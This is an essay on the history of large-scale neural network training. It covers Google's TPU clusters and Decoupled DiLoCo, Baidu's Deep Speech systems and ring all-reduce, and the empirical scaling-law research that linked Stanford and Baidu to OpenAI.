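In 2017 Google began using a supercomputer built for synchronous training. Google designed the machine's chips, called TPUs, for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The first version joined 256 of them with dedicated links. The 2025 version, Ironwood, joins 9,216, and each chip has six links that can carry 100 gigabytes a second in each direction. A gigabyte took 0.14 seconds over Stanford's Infiniband and would cross one of these links in 0.01 seconds. Jouppi and colleagues write that Google's methods for keeping these machines reliable follow those of high-performance computing, because both involve long jobs on many processors.

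Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously, with data parallelism across several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre, as *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes. Hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Each failure delayed training by only tens of seconds, instead of ten minutes or more, because the system carried on with fewer chips until the faulty ones recovered. According to Jouppi and colleagues, training progressed at 93% of its uninterrupted rate.

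This mostly favours Stanford's side of the dispute as it stood in 2013. Google, which had the most experience with loosely connected ordinary servers, moved to specialised chips, fast links and synchronous steps. It did not adopt Stanford's use of off-the-shelf hardware, because it designs both the chips and the links itself. Google also kept data parallelism, which the Stanford cluster had not used. Faster links made it practical to run many synchronised copies of a model, as LeCun had wanted.

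DistBelief's argument about slow and broken machines has become relevant again as clusters grow. *MCCL* (2026) reports that several laboratories are racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 chips, where some network part is almost certain to fail and a single failure can halt the whole job. Slowdowns are harder to detect than failures, and those caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average.

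A Google team proposed a partial return to asynchronous training in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). The system divides the chips into groups, usually eight, and each group trains its own copy of the network synchronously. In the background, each group sends its parameters to a central program in 24 pieces, each piece once every 24 steps. Suppose two groups have moved a parameter from 1.00 to 0.90 and 0.94 respectively. If they have done the same amount of work, the average change is a fall of 0.08. The central program treats this change as a gradient, updates its own value and sends the result back. The groups keep training in the meantime, and the program doesn't wait for any that are late or broken. The team says Dean and colleagues' 2012 paper inspired the design's parameter server.

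The team simulated failures on 1.2 million chips, each breaking down once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds overall. Ordinary synchronous training, even when it could carry on with fewer chips, spent 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for the new system. In tests on networks of up to 9 billion parameters, the new system produced models about as good as those from synchronous training.

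The new method also needs far less communication. In another simulation, with eight data centres, it needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). That is less than the capacity of the common Ethernet that Coates and colleagues ruled out in 2013. The team also used the method to train a real 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), by other researchers, describes a looser version in which the copies never have to match exactly.

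None of this has yet replaced synchronous training for the best models. Douillard writes that keeping identical chips in near-perfect step is still highly effective for them. The main reason to change is the size of future clusters. Jeff Dean and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who worked on both of Google's 2012 papers, were among the project's advisers.

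## What Baidu's lab took from this work

SVAIL's best-known system learned from labelled speech instead of unlabelled images. Most speech recognisers in 2014 were long chains of parts. Engineers designed features to extract from the sound, one model matched the features to phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), a dictionary turned phonemes into words, and specialists tuned each part. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) replaced most of the chain with one network that turns sound directly into letters.

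### From unlabelled images to labelled speech

One of the network's five layers is recurrent, meaning that each time step uses results from a neighbouring step. Many researchers preferred the LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent layer with "gates" that control what it remembers. Hannun and colleagues left the gates out. The time steps have to run one after another, so extra work in each step can slow the whole calculation. The Stanford group had also changed its network to suit the GPU, and Hannun and colleagues wrote that results like the 2013 cluster had inspired them to make scalable design choices first and work on the algorithms afterwards.

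A transcript gives the letters but not when the speaker says each one. The lab used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method that Alex Graves and others had published in 2006, to train on transcripts without anyone marking where each letter begins. At every time step, the network gives a probability to each letter and to a "blank". Suppose a recording has two steps, the transcript is "a", and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4 at both steps. Three sequences count as a single "a": "a" twice, "a" then blank, and blank then "a". Their probabilities add up to 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84, and training increases this total.

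Baidu collected 5,000 hours of people reading aloud, from 9,600 speakers, and public collections brought the total to more than 7,000 hours. The lab then mixed in noise from many short clips, because the network might have memorised ten hours of repeated noise and learned to subtract it. Each of the 15 to 20 training passes used new noise, so the network trained on over 100,000 hours of different audio. On 100 noisy test recordings, a network trained with added noise got 22.6% of words wrong, compared with 28.7% for one trained without it.

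Adding noise doesn't change what the speaker said, so every noisy copy could reuse the original recording's label. This weakened the old argument for unsupervised learning, which was that people could never supply enough labels. AlexNet had already shown how much a network could learn from labelled photographs, and Hannun and colleagues pointed to computer vision as the example to follow. But they also credited part of their inspiration to a 2009 paper by Honglak Lee, Ng and others on learning speech features from unlabelled audio.

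Deep Speech's results on recorded telephone conversations are good evidence that a simple network can beat a conventional system when it has enough training data. After training on 300 hours of calls, Deep Speech got 25.9% of words wrong, while a conventional system trained on the same collection got 20.5% wrong. With 2,300 hours, Deep Speech's error rate fell to 16.0%, below the best published result of 18.4%. The conventional system had improved only to 19.9% with 2,000 hours. Deep Speech's improvement somewhat exaggerates the effect of data, because the 16.0% came from four networks working together and the 25.9% from one.

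The lab trained each network on eight GPUs in four pairs, as the team explained in a 2015 post on NVIDIA's developer blog. Each pair worked on different examples, and within a pair each GPU took half of every recording. The recurrent layer runs through a recording both forwards and backwards, so one GPU started at the beginning and the other at the end. When they reached the middle, they exchanged values, and each then processed its own half in the other direction. The lab thus combined data parallelism, which Google had used, with the model parallelism of the Stanford cluster.

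### From weeks of training to days

A year later, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai et al., 2015) described a deeper recogniser for English and Mandarin. (The names are in alphabetical order, so Dario Amodei's name coming first doesn't mean he led the project.) The English version was trained on 11,940 hours of speech and the Mandarin version on 9,400. The best English network had 11 layers and 100 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many parameters as the largest Stanford network of 2013.

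In 2013, the Stanford group enlarged its network without adding images. Baidu's lab instead increased the size of its network and the amount of data together, a little at a time. In the post for NVIDIA, the Baidu team wrote that a network with too many parameters for its data memorises the examples, and one with too few can't learn enough from them.

A network with 70 million parameters fits easily on one GPU, so the lab no longer had to split it. Deep Speech 2 relied on data parallelism alone, usually with 8 or 16 GPUs. At every step, the GPUs had to add up their gradients, each about 280 megabytes, in an operation that supercomputer programmers call all-reduce.

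Amodei and colleagues wrote their own version of an existing method, the ring. Suppose there are four GPUs, and each cuts its gradient into pieces A, B, C and D. To keep the sums easy, let every slope on GPU 1 be 1, every slope on GPU 2 be 2, and so on, so that every total should come to 10. GPU 1 starts by sending piece A to GPU 2, which adds its own slope and gets 3. At the same time, GPU 2 sends B to GPU 3, GPU 3 sends C to GPU 4, and GPU 4 sends D to GPU 1. In the next step, each GPU passes on the running total it has just computed:

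| | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 | GPU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | D = 5 | A = 3 | B = 5 | C = 7 |
| After step 2 | C = 8 | D = 7 | A = 6 | B = 9 |
| After step 3 | B = 10 | C = 10 | D = 10 | A = 10 |

Each GPU now has the final total for one piece. In three more steps, the GPUs pass these totals round the ring until all four have everything. Each has sent six quarter-size pieces, or 1.5 times its gradient. With *N* GPUs the figure is

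2(*N* − 1)/*N*

times the gradient, which never reaches 2 however many GPUs join. If one central machine did the adding, its traffic would grow with every GPU.

The lab's code also avoided unnecessary copying between GPU memory and main memory, which had been a bottleneck for Raina's group in 2009. For one pass through the English data on eight GPUs, all-reduce took 13.6 hours with OpenMPI, a standard package, and 41 minutes with the lab's version. The speedup shrank as GPUs were added, to about four times with 128. With the 8 or 16 GPUs the lab usually used, whole training runs finished 2.5 times faster.

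The lab trained its models synchronously, partly because that made mistakes easier to find. A synchronous run gives the same result every time, so when two identical runs differed, the cause was often a serious bug. An asynchronous system like DistBelief usually gives slightly different results each time even without a bug, which can hide real ones.

With 16 GPUs, the system sustained about 50 trillion operations a second, or 3 trillion per GPU, around half the theoretical maximum. At that speed, a training run of 10<sup>19</sup> operations would take one GPU five and a half weeks and eight GPUs just under five days. This agrees with the reported reduction in training time from 3–6 weeks to 3–5 days.

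Training each network on all eight GPUs let the researchers see a result in five days, so they could drop a bad idea then and use each result to choose the next experiment. The faster training did not by itself give the lab more computing power. Training eight networks at the same time, one on each GPU, would have taken five and a half weeks, about as long as training them one after another on all eight.

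Many of those experiments were about algorithms. The lab cut the error rate on one test by 30%, from 13.6% to 9.5%, without changing the number of parameters. It did this by using more layers and batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside the network in a steady range. Increasing one type of network from 18 million to 100 million parameters cut the error by 27%, from 10.6% to 7.8%. Better design therefore helped about as much as making a network more than five times larger, and the lab found the better designs partly because it could train quickly.

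Size also changed which design looked best. Networks with gates beat simple ones at 38 million parameters, but at 100 million the simple network was slightly ahead and trained faster. The two large networks also differed in their other layers, so the gates may not be the only reason for the gap between them. Still, the result supports the suspicion behind the 2011 Stanford chart that small tests can favour the wrong algorithm.

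The lab released its GPU code for CTC as a free tool, Warp-CTC. Coates told RE-WORK, an events company, that the tool showed the lab's belief in combining deep learning with high-performance computing. Later projects also combined the two. DeepBench timed the basic operations of training on different chips, and "persistent" recurrent networks kept their parameters in a GPU's fastest memory between time steps. With Nvidia, the lab also developed mixed-precision training, which does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

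### Measuring what more data is worth

Deep Speech 2 also tested directly how the amount of training data affected accuracy. The network got 29.2% of words wrong with 120 hours of speech, 13.8% with 1,200 hours, and 8.5% with 12,000 hours. Amodei and colleagues reported that errors fell by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data. That fits the second increase, but the first cut errors by 53%, so the gains were shrinking. One likely reason is that the network stayed at 68 million parameters throughout, which limited how much it could learn from more data.

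Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, let the network grow with the data. They shuffled each training set and cut out subsets, each about twice as large as the last. For every subset, they searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on separate examples. This used about 50 years of GPU time. Over a wide range, the results fitted a power law:

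*ε* = *α m*<sup>*β*</sup>

where *ε* is the error, *m* is the amount of training data, *α* is a constant for the task and *β* is a negative exponent. If both axes of the graph are logarithmic, the points lie on a straight line with slope *β*. Ten times the data multiplies the error by 10<sup>*β*</sup>:

| Task | Exponent | Error left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
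| Image classification | −0.309 | 49% |
| German–English translation | −0.128 | 74% |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 81% |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 86% |

With an exponent of −0.3, for instance, ten times the data halves the part of the error that more data can remove, since 10<sup>−0.3</sup> is about 0.5. Suppose a recogniser gets 12% of characters wrong, and 2 points of that come from mistakes in the transcripts, which more data can't remove. Ten times the data would halve the other 10 points, leaving a total error of 7%, and another tenfold increase would leave 4.5%. Hestness and colleagues had not yet reached the level where only irremovable error is left on any real task.

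Different designs moved the line up or down but left its slope almost unchanged. Deep Speech 2 and a different speech network had nearly identical exponents, and so did two kinds of word-predicting network. Better algorithms can therefore be compared with more data. A design that cuts the error by 20% is worth about as much as doubling the data in speech, but about 29 times the data in word prediction, where the line is much shallower. The formula makes scale look reliable, but it also makes a good new algorithm look extremely valuable where progress from data is slow.

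The 2011 Stanford chart plotted results on one image task as only the number of features changed. Hestness and colleagues covered four fields and, in their image and language tests, increased the data several hundredfold. The chart showed only that larger was better, but the formula predicts how much better, so a laboratory can estimate what a result will cost before paying for the data and machines. Networks also didn't have to grow as fast as the data. Ten times as many images required a network about four times larger.

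The evidence is weakest for the largest training sets, which matter most for prediction. Errors there tended to drift above the line. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to networks that were too small or badly tuned, and further tuning did close much of the gap for language models. They also ran out of GPU memory, and their longest runs took six weeks. Their explanation is plausible, but treating every departure from the line as poor tuning makes the law hard to refute.

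Earlier theory had mostly predicted power-law exponents of −0.5 or −1, much steeper than those the lab found. According to the thesis *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), later theoretical work has explained the power law but not why the error eventually levels off.

### How far the credit goes back to Stanford

In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Ng traces a path from his Stanford group through Google Brain to Baidu, and calls the lab's straight-line result a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws. The Stanford link is easy to document. Ng, Coates and Catanzaro worked on both the 2013 cluster and Deep Speech, and Awni Hannun had tried a similar recurrent network earlier in 2014 with Ng and two other Stanford researchers. The Stanford system already used synchronous steps, networks designed around the GPU, and message-passing software from supercomputing.

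Google Brain's technical influence is harder to find. SVAIL kept data parallelism but did not use the main features of the YouTube experiment, which were ordinary processors, asynchronous updates and unlabelled data. It probably also benefited from Ng's experience of persuading a large company to pay for large-scale work.

Baidu was using GPUs for deep learning before the lab opened. It founded its Institute of Deep Learning in 2013, and Synced's *Interview with Andrew Ng* (2017) credits the company with progress in image and speech recognition before Ng joined. Ren Wu, a scientist at the institute, had begun working with GPUs through data analysis at HP Labs. In a 2014 interview for NVIDIA's *CUDA Spotlight*, he said that Baidu's deep learning products were answering billions of requests a day and that he wanted to train networks ten times bigger.

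Two months after joining, Ng told VentureBeat that Baidu had been the first company to build a GPU cluster for deep learning. He also praised Kai Yu, in Beijing, for getting deep learning into many products. The new lab's researchers used that cluster and planned to expand it. Hannun and colleagues thanked Jia Lei, whose earlier speech work at Baidu had motivated them.

The same article is the source of a popular story that someone at Baidu ordered 1,000 GPUs and had them within 24 hours. Adam Gibson, co-founder of another company, Skymind, told the story to contrast Baidu with Google. Gibson says only that "he" placed the order, which could mean Ng or Yu. Greg Diamos, an early member of SVAIL, claims in his MWC Barcelona speaker biography, *Greg Diamos*, to have co-invented the first training cluster with 1,000 GPUs. That makes the number more believable but doesn't confirm the delivery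 time. The lab normally used no more than 16 GPUs for any one network.

Much of the lab's skill with GPUs came from people who had learned it elsewhere. Diamos had a doctorate in computer engineering from Georgia Tech and had worked on CUDA at Nvidia. Catanzaro had trained models on GPUs at Berkeley before he worked with the Stanford group. He told Lambert, in *Why Nvidia builds open models*, that Nvidia had turned libraries he wrote into a product once it became interested in deep learning. Deep Speech used cuDNN, an Nvidia library he had co-written. The ring method also came from elsewhere, and Amodei and colleagues cited earlier work for it.

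Diamos recounts first-hand how the scaling research began in Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024). Jesse Engel, a materials scientist at the lab, was varying every setting in the speech system when one of his graphs showed a simple relationship between accuracy, data and network size. Diamos later took over a group of about 40 researchers, who spent roughly a year trying to break the relationship and couldn't. He doesn't mention the Stanford chart. He misdates the 2017 paper to 2016, but *Deep Speech 2* does list Engel as an author.

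Diamos's biography also says that he discovered scaling laws and wrote the first paper on them, two years before OpenAI. In the paper, Hestness and colleagues claim only to be the first to measure these trends across a broad range of fields and models. They cite theoretical power laws from 1992 and a 2001 study by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, whose results on a billion words of text also seemed to follow a power law. Banko and Brill were working on how to choose between easily confused words. Language research of this kind had encouraged Raina's group in 2009, so Baidu and Stanford may have drawn on a common source.

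Ng's word "precursor" is fair, but his description is imprecise. He says that performance improved in a straight line as the lab scaled up a model, but the main graphs showed the effect of adding data, with the best network size chosen at each point. OpenAI's 2020 work measured the separate effects of data, model size and computation. Ng and Coates were not among the paper's nine authors, and both had left by the time it came out. The Stanford work explains why Baidu had a laboratory with the people and machines to study scale. The power law came more from Engel's experiments, the year of checking that followed, and earlier research on learning curves.

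Amodei is the clearest personal link to OpenAI. Kantrowitz (2025) reports in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that he joined Baidu in November 2014, after studying biology at Princeton and Stanford. Some of the team doubted him because he had no background in machine learning, but Diamos read his code and urged them to hire him. Amodei told Kantrowitz that the "very smooth trends" in the speech results had a big impact on him. After Baidu, he spent ten months at Google Brain and joined OpenAI in 2016, where he later led the GPT-3 project. He had left Baidu before the 2017 study was finished, so he took only the early speech results with him. Diamos remembers him as the colleague who best understood what those results implied.

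Kantrowitz writes that turf battles and interference from powerful people in China then caused an exodus and the lab fell apart. Ng declined to comment. The account suggests the collapse happened around the time of OpenAI's founding in 2015, but Ng stayed until 2017 and the lab's scaling paper appeared that December.

Amodei's confidence in scaling seems to have grown in stages. In 2026 he told the podcaster Patel that he still held the hypothesis he had written down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". But when an interviewer in a16z's *Improving AI* asked what had convinced him the trend would continue, he named GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.
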